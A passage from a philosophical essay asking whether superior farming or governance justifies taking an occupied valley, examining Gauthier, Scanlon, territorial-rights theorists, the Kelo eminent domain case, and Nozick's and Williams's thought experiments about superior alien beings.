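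The occupants' protection comes from Rawls's description of the representatives, who want independence, security, and the respect of other peoples as equals, rather than the greatest possible wealth for their people. If they cared mostly about grain, they would accept a rule of paid expulsion for the same reasons that individual choosers did. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge have objected that individuals, rather than peoples, should be the parties to a worldwide agreement. Someone who agrees with them and counts only primary goods returns to the earlier figures of 200 and 167.5.

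Rawls imagines two countries that begin with equal wealth and population. One industrializes, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the richer country for the benefit of the other. By the same reasoning, a people may get less from its land than it could, and the occupants can claim that freedom. But in his example the loss from that choice falls on the leisurely people themselves, whereas in the valley much of it falls on the newcomers, who have only 80 measures each.

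### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, lets the parties know who they are and does not require them to care about one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he treats morality as a set of constraints that self-interested people accept because each does better when everyone accepts them. They divide the gains from cooperation so that the largest concession anyone makes, as a fraction of what that person could have claimed, is as small as possible. When two peoples bargain over grain, this means splitting the gains equally.

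The result depends on what each side would have if they failed to agree. Suppose each would then have what it could get by force, and that driving out the occupants would cost every newcomer 30 measures a year in guards and weapons. Without an agreement, the newcomers would have 300 measures each and the occupants 20. A peaceful departure would save 120,000 measures, and splitting that equally between the two groups would give each occupant 80 and each newcomer 315. The occupants would have agreed to leave for less than they had before anyone threatened them. If expulsion cost nothing, the newcomers could not gain by bargaining.

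Gauthier rejects this starting point. His proviso, adapted from Nozick's reading of Locke, forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. People bring to the bargain only what they hold without having taken advantage of the others. If the occupants start from 100 measures a year and the newcomers from 80, an equal split of the gains from a move gives the occupants 550 and the newcomers 192.5, the same figures as Nozick's halfway price. If the occupants will share the land but not leave, an equal split gives them 325 and the newcomers 136.25. So the proviso is worth 470 measures a year to an occupant willing to move.

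The newcomers' reason to accept the proviso is less clear. Gauthier argues that people will not willingly cooperate with someone who has taken advantage of them, so anyone who wants their cooperation must first give up the spoils. But the newcomers want the land and can farm it without help. Gauthier himself says that without the prospect of agreement and society "the proviso would have no rationale". *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) notes that he elsewhere counts a pact against mutually destructive conflict as cooperation, which could give the newcomers a reason for restraint. However, such a ban on force would be a product of the bargain instead of a condition for it, so its terms would depend on who could hurt whom, and the occupants would be back at 80 measures. Hume's account of creatures too weak to resist raises much the same difficulty.

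Even if the newcomers accept the proviso, it may not forbid expulsion, because Gauthier decides whether a person is better or worse off by comparing his situation with what he could expect if the other party were absent. On this test, a man who pollutes a river and kills the fish downstream does not violate the proviso, since he would have been just as well off with nobody living there. Neither does a self-sufficient Columbus who crowds the natives, since he does not profit from their presence. If the valley had been empty, the newcomers could have farmed all of it and had 330 measures each, which is what unpaid expulsion gives them. So although expulsion makes the occupants much worse off, the newcomers gain nothing from the occupants' presence.

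Gauthier's reply is that the proviso gives people a right to the effects of their labour, so anyone who seizes a cultivated field must compensate the farmer in full, though not at the market price. He also thinks people can gain exclusive rights to land where such rights benefit everyone. These rights would protect settled farmers if he could derive them from his principles. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that he can't, and that his principles give people wide liberties to use material things but few rights against interference by others. In that case, anyone may farm the valley, not only its occupants.

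Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, find a further fault in comparing people's situation with what it would have been in the other party's absence. On this test, a cruel slave owner does not worsen his slaves' situation if a crueller neighbour would otherwise have owned them. Likewise, newcomers who leave the occupants with 20 measures do not worsen their situation if some other people would have come and left them with 10. Colonial powers with rivals could often have truthfully claimed this.

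Gauthier applies his theory to the European settlement of America. He proposes four signs that a society has reached a higher stage of development: material well-being, breadth of opportunity, average length of life and density of population. He thinks European technology was superior by these measures and turned practices the natives had needed to survive "into a form of play". According to González-Castán's *El contractualismo liberal de Gauthier como falsa ideología*, Gauthier concludes that the natives have no grounds to complain that Europeans settled without their consent, because they could not have understood the new technology in advance and so could not have consented. González-Castán objects that a people may see no value in a dense population if they can no longer hunt as they did.

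That excuse for not asking doesn't apply in the valley, where the occupants understand the figures and have said no. The newcomers can't find another excuse in Gauthier's argument either. In a 1979 review, he defended expropriating aboriginal land as long as the owners ended up no worse off. *Aboriginal Rights* (1981) replied that his arguments work only if different moral principles hold for different peoples, with Europeans getting the better protection. This is a strong reply to Gauthier, but it doesn't work against an idealized appropriator, who would give up his own land on the same terms.

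Gauthier also argues for the proviso from an impartial standpoint. He imagines an ideal actor who doesn't know which person she is and would therefore forbid anyone to make others worse off for their own advantage. This keeps the newcomers' strength from counting, but only by bringing back a veil of ignorance. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, objects that the rights people bring to Gauthier's bargain do not come from any agreement. Those rights protect the occupants, and the bargain only gets them a better price.

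### Reasons nobody could reject

Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks which principles people could reasonably reject if they were all looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. An act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle permitting it. Stronger people have no advantage, because a threat is not a reason for rejecting a principle. People also don't have to choose principles without knowing who they will be, since each person objects from his own position. In its simplest form, the test compares the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection any one person has to its alternatives.

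Welfare is a rough measure of these objections. An occupant loses at least 1.61 if expelled without compensation, while a newcomer loses 1.42 if such expulsion is forbidden. The occupant can therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits uncompensated expulsion, even though this would raise total welfare if L is below 4.06.

Paid expulsion is a closer case. Compared with being left alone, an expelled occupant loses L but gains 0.69 in grain, while a ban leaves a newcomer 1.25 worse off. The occupant has the stronger objection if L is above 1.95. If sharing is possible, a newcomer can no longer complain that he is stuck at 80 measures, only that he has 167.5 instead of 280, a difference of 0.51. The occupant has the same grain whether he shares or is paid to leave, so his objection to expulsion is the whole of L. His refusal of the payment suggests that L is above 0.69, which is enough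 to make his objection the stronger one.

| Paid expulsion becomes worse than the alternative when L is above | Alternative: sharing | Alternative: leaving the occupants alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare (Harsanyi) | 2.06 | 5.70 |
| Strongest individual objection (Scanlon) | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The option of sharing also weakens the occupants' position if they refuse it. Each occupant would gain 0.69 in grain by sharing, and refusing would deprive each newcomer of 0.74. The occupants' objection to sharing is stronger than the newcomers' objection to being refused only if living on half their land, among strangers who outnumber them four to one, is as bad as a loss of 1.43 or more. That may well be true of a small people that fears for its language or religion. If it isn't, Scanlon's test would require the occupants to let the newcomers in,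 which Kant would never require.

Scanlon allows objections that are not about welfare, and the occupants have some. They can't simply say that the valley is theirs, because the principle is supposed to settle who has a claim to it. But they can say that everyone, newcomers included, needs a secure home to plan a life. The newcomers can ask why one people should hold so much better land than another. In *Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, Tideman (2006) imagines a similar question from someone in a developed country who wants nomads to share their territory with all humanity. The nomad begins by asking whether the questioner's own society does everything it should. An impartial newcomer would need a good answer, and would have to show that his people are ready to share their other land on the terms they propose for the valley.

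If the newcomers are close to starving, they have a much stronger objection to being shut out. Suppose each of them has 20 measures instead of 80 and needs 30 to live. Together they lack 40,000, which they could grow on a twenty-fifth of the valley. Each occupant would lose only 4 of his 100 measures, and he could not reasonably put those 4 ahead of other people's lives. Newcomers who farmed no better than the occupants would need two-fifths of the valley to grow the same amount. So when the claim rests on need, better farmers are entitled to less land, the reverse of what the better-use argument implies. Even if the newcomers could not farm there, each occupant could give them 40 measures and keep 60. Need would justify expulsion only if there were no other way to provide the newcomers with land or grain.

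### Whether the numbers count

Scanlon compares individual objections without adding them up. He imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, in great pain, and can be freed now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. By the same reasoning, it makes no difference whether the newcomers who want the valley outnumber its occupants by four to one or forty to one. At forty to one, with each newcomer gaining as much as before, a utilitarian would expel the occupants unless L was above 50, but Scanlon's figure would still be 1.95.

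Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), argued that Scanlon should give up this restriction. The valley example shows why someone might agree. If L is 2, an occupant's objection to paid expulsion is 1.31 and a newcomer's objection to a ban is 1.25. It seems odd that so small a difference should decide the matter against any number of newcomers. The restriction can also work against the occupants. If L is 1.9, each occupant's objection falls to 1.21, and a single newcomer who stood to gain as much as the others would have a strong enough objection to justify removing a thousand people.

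Scanlon lets numbers break a tie. If a rescuer can save either one person or two others from the same harm, and gives the second of the two no weight, that person could complain that his presence had made no difference. Some philosophers go further and add up objections, but only those comparable to the strongest one on the other side. That view rules out adding together 800,000 people's objections to missing one measure of grain each. But going from 80 measures to 280 is a large gain, and most people who allow any adding would count it. The occupants could then lose when L is 2, though probably not when it is 5, and somewhere in between people will have to judge without a formula.

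### Being judged fairly and being given a reason

An impartial newcomer could apply Scanlon's test by himself. The test concerns what people could reasonably reject, not what they do reject, so the occupants' actual refusal is not decisive. If he applies the test correctly, he may seem not to need to consult them.

But impartiality as defined for the thought experiment does not guarantee that he applies this test. Suppose L is 3 and sharing is impossible. An impartial utilitarian counts each occupant's loss in full and still decides on paid expulsion, because the newcomers together gain more. He can truthfully tell an occupant that he gave everyone's interests equal weight. But this doesn't give the occupant what Scanlon requires, which is a reason to accept a loss of 2.31 so that other people, none of whom would lose as much without the valley, can have more grain.

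Suppose the newcomer has such a reason but never tells the occupants. The occupants then have a complaint, like that of someone who rightly loses a court case when the court refuses to say why. The complaint is limited, because an explanation would satisfy it and the newcomer would still keep the valley.

Scanlon's account of the value of choice gives a stronger argument for asking the occupants. People have reason to want outcomes to depend on their choices partly because they usually know best what will suit them. That reason disappears if the newcomer makes no factual errors. But people also want to make certain choices themselves because the choice expresses something about them, as when someone picks a present for his wife, and because having others choose for them marks them as incompetent. These reasons remain however well someone else would choose. They are especially strong when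 the choice is whether to leave one's country, and they support a principle that gives the occupants a veto.

Contractualists have to justify the occupants' veto to the newcomers, who lose by it. If sharing is impossible, each newcomer loses 1.25 a year because the occupants may refuse, and he can fairly ask whether the dignity of choosing is worth that much. If sharing is possible, he loses only 0.51 from a veto over leaving. The occupants have a weaker case for a further veto over sharing, because sharing their valley does not force them to leave home, and each newcomer would lose another 0.74 if they refused.

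## Efficient use as a claim to territory since the 1990s

Each occupant could individually hold a veto over leaving home, but the occupants may also claim a collective right to make the laws of the valley. Political philosophers call this a territorial right and distinguish it from property, since a foreigner who buys a farm does not gain the right to make the country's laws. They wrote little about territorial rights until fairly recently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice*, one reason may be the influence of Rawls, who assumed for simplicity a closed society that nobody could leave. More recently, philosophers have argued over what connects a particular people to a particular place, and some think that good use of the land is part of the answer.

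### Whether use counts at all

Margaret Moore opposes any efficiency test for territory, and is among the critics who think Locke judged the use of land by European habits. She and Avery Kolers also object to later theories that compare how intensively peoples use their land, because people value places in many ways and these theories assume one of them. For example, a forest that a people keeps for hunting or burial will look wasted under an efficiency test.

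The Israeli political theorist Tamar Meisels (2002), in *'A Land without a People'*, replies that beneficial use is morally relevant to who rightfully owns a territory. She accepts only a moderated principle, under which use is one of several components of entitlement, and she describes that component as the way in which people *have put* the land to use. The occupants' ditches and fields already exist, while the newcomers have not used the valley and their million measures are only a forecast. So her principle, read literally, supports the occupants. It could support the newcomers only in a different dispute, where both peoples had worked the same land and one had done it much better.

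Meisels later proposed that claimants should have built some infrastructure on the land, while David Miller thinks they should have increased its material value. Kolers (2017), in *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights*, thinks all such attempts to soften Locke's test face a dilemma. If nomads' way of living counts as waste, others may dispossess them, which would often kill them. If it does not, almost nothing counts as waste and the test excludes nobody. A softened test also accepts claims from people who ruin their land, for example by contaminating the soil with uranium tailings.

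Kolers's main example is the Nukak, a nomadic people of the Colombian Amazon. The food they leave at their camps turns into compost, and the abandoned camps become wild orchards. Outsiders who came upon an orchard might assume that nobody had made it and ask a court which of them could use it best. The idealized appropriator would not make this mistake, because he knows how the occupants use their land.

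Another of Kolers's objections also applies to the appropriator. An efficiency test needs a single measure for comparing uses, but the two sides disagree partly about what land is for. Kolers adds that, at least within limits, the best use of a place depends on who has a right to it, so the best use cannot determine who has the right. If the owner of a plot wants a garden, a garden is its best use, even if the plot would be worth more as a car park. The difficulty is that Kolers doesn't say whether a harvest ten times as large would exceed those limits.

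Kolers's own test is "plenitude". A people has a claim to a place if the place is full by that people's own standard and they have a sustainable plan for keeping it full. The occupants presumably meet this test, and the newcomers have not yet filled the place. But Kolers gives the past no weight in itself. If the newcomers expelled the occupants and remade the valley, the occupants' descendants might be owed compensation and a place to live in their own way, but not necessarily the valley, which would have become a different place. Kolers says that emptying a place undermines a claim to it, which helps people who still know their land and want it back more than those who have had to learn another way of life.

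### Creating value by governing well

The philosopher Cara Nine adapts Locke so that communities can earn territory by working on it together. In his review of her 2012 book, *Global Justice and Territory*, Mathias Risse explains that she applies Locke's ideas of desert, efficiency and autonomy to the building of a just society. A community deserves a place if its value comes largely from the just institutions the community has built there. Risse illustrates this with Tolkien's Orcs, who dig elaborate mines under Isengard to prepare for future misdeeds. The digging changes the land a great deal but gives them no claim to it.

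On this view the newcomers' skill at farming matters little, but their impartiality may matter a lot. People who give equal weight to everyone's interests might well govern the valley more justly than its occupants do. Risse notes that Nine's criteria can conflict, because desert depends on what a community has done and efficiency on what it will do, and he criticizes her for not exploring the conflict. If efficiency can outweigh desert, her theory supports a takeover by better managers; if it can't, the theory is open to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection that it looks only backwards. A state's past achievements don't show that the rivals it keeps out would have achieved less.

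Nine's theory opposes the takeover on two grounds. She gives a legitimate political community a prima facie claim to the territory within its borders, and she thinks forcing people to relocate is an untenable way to make access to resources fairer. This would rule out both kinds of expulsion. But the protection covers only communities able to meet minimal standards of justice, and Risse thinks her standards are too demanding because they seem to exclude even decent societies that are not fully just. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem for theories that make territorial rights depend on justice. These theories imply that if nineteenth-century Morocco was too unjust to have such rights, France did not violate any by colonizing it.

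Miller avoids this problem because he counts other kinds of value. A nation not only improves its land but also buries its dead and builds monuments there, so the land comes to matter to its members in a way it does not matter to anyone else. Conquest then wrongs them even if the conquerors would grow more grain and govern better, because the conquerors cannot offer this kind of value.

### A claim to come in

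Michael Blake and Risse argue that humanity owns the earth in common, and that this gives outsiders a claim against people who under-use their share. A state under-uses its territory if its population is small for the value of the land and resources it controls, compared with other states. They argue that such a state should admit more immigrants, while a state that uses its territory at the average rate or above may refuse them.

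At the land values used for the left-libertarians' rent, the valley is worth 500,000 measures a year and the newcomers' land elsewhere is worth 100,000. The valley has five-sixths of the total value, so it should have five-sixths of the 5,000 people, or about 4,167. About 3,167 newcomers may move in, and nobody has to leave.

The newcomers' skill affects this figure only through the value of the land. If the bidders who set the price farmed the way the occupants do, and the valley sold for 50,000, only 667 newcomers could come. Moore and Kolers object to this effect of skill, because it requires a people that farms gently to admit more newcomers on the ground that others would farm the land more intensively.

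Proportionality alone does not protect the occupants from removal. If the two peoples changed places, 4,000 people would live on land worth 500,000 and 1,000 on land worth 100,000, which is close to proportionate. Blake and Risse's view rules out this exchange because it gives outsiders only a claim to enter. Risse recommends immigration partly because it redistributes people without force, and he says that states could admit people gradually to avoid undermining what they have built. A common owner who has been shut out can ask for his share, but he has no more right to expel the other owners than they have to expel him.

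If the newcomers' population had doubled in the last century, should the occupants make room for the extra people? In *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, Miller raises this objection against A. John Simmons, whose Lockean theory also gives everyone a right to a fair share of the earth. Miller thinks that states can influence how many children people have, and that a state that fails to do so shouldn't be able to demand land from its neighbours. He makes an exception for people who lose their land through no fault of their own, for example to rising seas. Nine and Risse would also make room for them.

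In the same article, Miller imagines two people on an island, one of whom takes most of the good land and leaves the other just enough to live on. Miller says that being first is not enough to justify the larger share, but he concedes that the taker might justify it by showing that he can make better use of the land or that the inequality benefits the other person too. In the valley, the people with the larger share are the worse farmers, so they would need some other justification for keeping so much of it, such as the value their history has given the place.

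### When circumstances change

Locke protects land that its holder uses, and Simmons develops this into the view that people own what they have made part of their continuing projects. Miller argues that, on this view, newcomers could move onto any estate whose owner neglected it. The state could not appeal to its own property laws, because the newcomers never agreed to them. Citizens would therefore have to cultivate their land energetically to keep the country's territory intact.

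Simmons answers that people who work on a thing mark it as theirs and keep it until they deliberately abandon it. Miller compares this to putting a towel on a sun lounger in the morning and claiming it for the rest of the day. If a person's projects justify his owning something, Miller asks, why should he still own it after it has dropped out of his projects and become part of someone else's?

Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1992. According to his supersession thesis, a change in circumstances can alter what people are entitled to, so a once rightful holding or a once wrongful taking may cease to be so. Suppose the newcomers seize a tenth of the valley, and a flood then permanently destroys their own land. The seizure was wrong, but the occupants would now have to take the newcomers in anyway, so it may no longer be wrong for the newcomers to stay.

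Does the arrival of a much better farmer count as such a change? The occupants need their land as much as before, it has the same place in their lives, and no one else is put in need. But if the valley is left as it is, other people now forgo 900,000 measures a year, where before they gave up nothing. Anyone who thinks this is enough to cancel the occupants' right is using a threshold that counts forgone gains, and still has to say how large those gains must be.

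Supersession helps the newcomers more after they have taken the valley. In sixty years their grandchildren will have farms, schools and graves there, and the occupants' grandchildren may have settled elsewhere. On Waldron's view, the right to the valley could by then have passed to the newcomers' descendants. Simmons rejects this because he thinks land rights pass to the heirs of those who lost the land. Even if Waldron is right, his thesis is about who may hold the land later, so it does not permit the newcomers to take it now. An impartial newcomer who counted on supersession would also have to accept that another people might do the same to his own grandchildren.

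### Life plans that depend on a place

In *Territorial Sovereignty*, Anna Stilz treats occupancy, basic justice and collective self-determination as the three values that justify a system of territorial states. She connects occupancy with what she calls located life plans. Most people's work, friendships and worship depend on continuing to live in a particular place, and a forced move disrupts nearly all of them at once. In *Justice and Colonialism*, Moore (2016) also describes land as the background to indigenous people's projects and plans, and she regards the resulting right against dispossession as relatively uncontroversial.

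This gives a reason to think it wrong to expel an occupant even with payment, since the occupant who receives 200 measures has lost the setting in which he meant to use them. A utilitarian will say that L already includes this loss. Someone who believes in occupancy rights can answer, as Nozick does about title, that the newcomers may not impose the loss, however much they gain or pay.

Bentham's advice to give long notice is harder to answer, because the people who would have to leave in sixty years have not made any plans yet. A right based only on present life plans gives them little protection. The occupants could still object as a people that outsiders had decided their future, which may be why Stilz includes self-determination as a separate value.

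Moore thinks that a right not to be expelled is too weak. Many indigenous peoples stayed on their land while waves of settlers arrived, and still regard themselves as dispossessed. Any one settler's reason to enter may outweigh the disturbance he causes, but Moore says it is a fallacy to infer that thousands may enter. Similarly, any one runner might win a race by running faster, but they would not all win if they all did. She concludes that indigenous people need control over their land as well as permission to remain on it. By this reasoning the occupants could refuse to share their land, and could object to Blake and Risse's 3,167 immigrants, who would make up three-quarters of the valley's population. Lea Ypi, by contrast, argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association on unequal terms, which denies its members equality and reciprocity in making decisions.

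### Kelo v. City of New London

Complaints about rule by outsiders do not arise when a government takes land from its own citizens, as in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, Connecticut, was a poor city with unemployment nearly double the state's. In 1998 the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research centre next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, and the city approved a plan to redevelop 90 acres there with a hotel, homes and offices. The city expected the plan to bring more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue. Most owners sold. Nine owners of 15 properties refused, and the city's development agent began proceedings to take their land for compensation. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, nobody claimed that any of the properties was in poor condition.

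The US Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. The Constitution allows takings only for "public use". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, followed earlier cases in reading this as public purpose, and held that economic development qualifies. He deferred to the city's judgment that the area needed the plan. The owners asked the Court to at least require reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would arrive, but he refused because he thought courts should not second-guess legislatures on such questions.

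The majority did not endorse better use alone as a justification for taking land. Stevens repeated that the state may not take A's property merely to give it to B, even if it pays A. The owners had asked what would stop a city from transferring land to someone simply because he would use it more productively and pay more tax. Stevens answered that such a one-to-one transfer, outside any development plan, would raise a suspicion of private purpose, and that courts could deal with such cases as they arose. In a concurrence excerpted in Open Casebook's *Kelo v. City of New London*, Justice Anthony Kennedy added that the Constitution forbids transfers meant to benefit favoured private parties if the public benefits are only incidental or a pretext.

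The Court was prepared to look for bias but took the city's word on productivity. An idealized appropriator would pass Kennedy's test, and Stevens's suspicion of one-to-one transfers would be unfounded in his case. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent, excerpted in JURIST's *Eminent domain ruling* (2005), made a broader objection: the government could now take any private property and give it to another private owner, so long as the new owner might "upgrade" it. She argued that if the ordinary benefits of private use make a taking public, the words "for public use" no longer exclude any taking.

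Many states responded to the ruling by restricting takings for economic development. In New London, the planned project and several later ones fell through, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Pfizer left, and the submarine maker Electric Boat now occupies its building. *Development booming at Fort Trumbull in New London*, in the local newspaper The Day, called the ruling a pyrrhic victory for the city. Several parcels had been vacant for almost 20 years when the city sold 6.28 acres to a developer for $500,001, according to The Day's *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects*. The council later approved nearly $6.5 million in tax breaks for a plan to build 500 apartments. A community centre has opened on another parcel, according to *Parcel 3B* (2025), a page from the city's development agency, RCDA. The former site of Susette Kelo's pink house was still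 vacant in July 2025, according to *Kelo site Ft Trumbull* (2025), an account by an eminent domain lawyer who visited. The house itself now stands in another neighbourhood.

Any later gain at Fort Trumbull has to make up for about two decades in which much of the land produced almost nothing. A supporter of the city could say that the area may yet become more productive than it was, since Electric Boat's hiring has created a demand for homes, but that hiring was not part of the plan. The project's failure shows how little the city had to prove before it could take the houses, though one case does not show that such forecasts usually fail.

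Three dissenting judges on Connecticut's supreme court had agreed that the plan had a valid public purpose, but would have blocked the takings because the city had not given clear and convincing evidence that the benefits would come. Such evidence would have satisfied them, but O'Connor would presumably still have voted against the city.

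## Superior beings: Nozick's visitors and Williams's benevolent aliens

The newcomers farm ten times as well as the occupants, but no appropriator so far has been a higher kind of being. People do take land from creatures they consider lower than themselves, as when a farmer drains a marsh where frogs live, and most feel little guilt about it. If the newcomers stood to the occupants as the farmer stands to the frogs, the better-use argument might succeed, even for someone who rejects it between human beings.

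### Nozick's visitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, soon after defending side constraints, Nozick examines a position he labels "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It lets us harm an animal if the benefit to people or other animals is greater than the loss, but forbids us to sacrifice a human being. Nozick thinks this gives animals too little protection. He asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as most people think we stand to animals, and whether they could justifiably treat us as means.

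Nozick imagines a scale with three moral statuses. Nobody may sacrifice a being of status 1 for any other creature. Others may sacrifice a being of status 2 only for beings higher on the scale, and a being of status 3 for its equals as well. Most people would put animals in status 3 and humans in status 1, which leaves status 2 empty. "Perhaps we occupy status 2!" he writes. In that case, the rule against using people would forbid only using them for the sake of other people.

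Nothing in our experience counts against this. Creatures of status 2 who had never met their superiors would make the same moral judgments as creatures of status 1, since the two theories differ only about cases that nobody has faced. So a firm conviction that the newcomers may not take the valley is equally good evidence for a constraint that binds everyone and for one that holds only between equals.

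Suppose the occupants do have status 2, and that superior newcomers must meet the condition Nozick states for animals. The newcomers' gain must then exceed the occupants' loss, but the newcomers need not choose the option that does the most good. They may therefore expel the occupants without compensation whenever L, the occupants' yearly loss from removal itself, is below 4.06, even though compensating them would do more good.

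Nozick also imagines visitors who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that our psychologists can identify, and then, by their own account, through fourteen more. The visitors cannot explain the later stages to us, but they report that anyone who reaches those stages sees that the visitors may sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. Nozick notes that such a sequence may deteriorate after some point, since people also have to pass through earlier stages to reach senility. But he grants that it is hard to think about such authorities without doubting our own view, because we know we can be wrong.

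If the visitors rank above us, human beings may have new permissions too. Nozick asks whether a person could then sacrifice another human being for the visitors' benefit. An occupant who opened the valley to the visitors might be doing right, though he would be a traitor if he opened it to human farmers.

Nozick leaves these questions open. He doubts that intelligence alone could explain the constraints on how we treat people, because cleverer beings might then have no duty to limit how they treat us. He conjectures that the ability to plan a life, which the constraints protect, matters because it is how people give their lives meaning. The occupants would keep this ability whoever arrived, just as a frog keeps its abilities when the farmer arrives. The visitors could therefore say that planning a life puts us above frogs but not on the visitors' level.

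### Distance and level

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, recalls Nozick arguing for vegetarianism. On this argument, if we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, then visitors who are more intelligent than us by the same margin may eat us. Williams replies that the meat-eater may care about the animals' absolute level of understanding rather than the margin, and the visitors' arrival would not lower our level.

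This is a good reply for the occupants. Unlike a frog, they can follow the harvest figures, refuse an offer and ask why they have to go, however clever the newcomers are. The visitors might set the absolute level higher, perhaps at the end of their fourteen extra stages, but they would then have to explain why that level is the one that counts. There is at least an explanation for setting it at the ability to ask for and understand reasons, because others can owe a justification to a being with that ability.

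Williams thinks we should not wait for the outcome of this debate before defending ourselves. If the visitors proposed to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to discuss their rights at all. He quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down.

### The benevolent managers

Williams finds the cases of hostile aliens and of aliens who have come only to help easy. In his harder case, the aliens are reasonably good-looking, extremely benevolent, and much more experienced than we are at running peaceable societies. They have found that they need to run these societies themselves, and that too much cultural autonomy or assertiveness in a species is destabilizing. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of our other peculiarities.

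Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and Williams expects the utilitarians to collaborate. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already use this ethical idea whenever we rush to save people from a burning building knowing only that they are human. We never need to state it, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply. He denies that there is any cosmic scale on which humans are important, but thinks it is enough that they are more important to us.

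The collaborators need arguments that humans can understand but that are not peculiar to humans, so presumably they share some moral principles with the aliens. Williams grants that there may be principles every rational being could accept. These would not necessarily favour the collaborators, since they may not settle how two very different species should live together. Perhaps the species could at best agree not to attack each other and to keep their distance, which is roughly what Kant wanted from settlers.

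But suppose humans and the aliens are to live together. The shared principles may then fail to justify our prejudices, and may even fail to justify letting us keep them, if the aliens know from long experience that tolerating such prejudices leads to instability and injustice. On these assumptions, Williams thinks the collaborators must be right. The aliens, still benevolent and fair-minded, might even conclude that we are unreformable and that nothing in this part of the universe will improve until somebody removes us. Williams does not claim that they would conclude this, or that every believer in universal principles would have to agree. But a believer who was reluctant to agree could not be sure that his reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

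The aliens' justification for taking over is good management, and Williams doesn't say whether they would get more out of the earth than we do. They are closer to rulers who claim a territory because they would govern it best than to Locke's industrious farmer. A claim based on productivity is perhaps easier to resist than one based on good management, since people would find it harder to say that they don't want peace than that they don't want more grain.

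Williams's universal moralist, however, judges institutions by their results. A Kantian also believes in principles that bind every rational being, and one of these forbids the aliens to rule or remove a people they could leave alone. He can join the resisters without appealing to his species. Williams needs the case in which the aliens have to live with us and tolerating us makes things worse for others. Even then, he shows only that someone who thinks the best outcome decides the matter has no principled way to refuse.

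Loyalty also gives the resisters a reason to fight without showing that the aliens are doing anything wrong, and the aliens may be loyal to their own species. In the valley, where both peoples are human, the occupants could appeal only to loyalty to their own people, and the newcomers could make the same appeal. Williams notices that critically minded people tend to approve of such loyalty in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones. He says that why they do so is a good question, but he does not answer it. The obvious answer is that subordinate groups are usually defending something they have a right to, but in that case the right, rather than loyalty, justifies their resistance.

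### Singer, Savulescu and Grau

Peter Singer, whose attack on "speciesism" is Williams's main target, accepted the conclusion that Williams meant as a warning. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge would decide to remove us. But he holds that if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". A Kantian could say the same words while resisting the aliens, so Singer's answer depends on what he thinks is right as well as on his refusal to be tribal.

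The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that species membership is arbitrary, because it consists in being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes, and he thinks neither matters morally. If we discovered that half our neighbours were made of silicon, we would hardly mind. Grau answers that Williams is using the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than biology and would still include the silicon neighbours. This seems right about how people talk. But it makes the boundary of the species less fixed than the resisters need, since the managerial aliens might also come to count as some of us after living here for a few generations.

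Savulescu thinks a human may resist aliens who try to kill him for the sake of a better world, because self-interest can give him a reason to resist even where morality requires him to give up his life. Grau replies that this changes the subject. Williams had asked whether a believer in universal principles could *morally* justify resisting, and Savulescu seems to concede that such a believer may not be able to. Savulescu treats moral status as a matter of degree, and accepts that on this view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live".

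Williams also attacked the impartial observer whose judgment many utilitarians treat as the standard. Someone who took on all the world's suffering as if it were his own would find it unendurable, he says, and would annihilate the planet if he could. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer should count happiness as well as suffering. Grau thinks the happiness would be little consolation, and that we should not let a figure who could hardly stay sane tell us how to live. The objection that the suffering would be unendurable is weaker against the idealized appropriator than against Williams's observer, because the newcomers have to give the occupants' grief its full weight but need not feel all of it, just as a fair judge need not feel the pain of every victim who comes to court.

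Grau suspects that the two sides have different sensibilities, so one abandons a theory over an implication that the other accepts as a hard truth. He may be right about Singer and Williams, but much of the disagreement about superior beings is about whether they could outrank us at all.

### Above persons

The bioethicist Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that superior beings probably could not have a higher moral status than persons. Moral status is how much a being counts compared with others. On the view he discusses, a person is a being capable of practical reasoning, or of holding others accountable and being held accountable in turn. Personhood is a threshold, so reasoning better does not raise the moral status of someone who has passed it. If technology greatly increased a person's powers of reasoning, Buchanan says, the result would presumably be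 an enhanced person rather than a higher kind of being. The view explains why people who reason badly have the same rights as people who reason well. It also protects the occupants, because superior newcomers would only be very capable persons.

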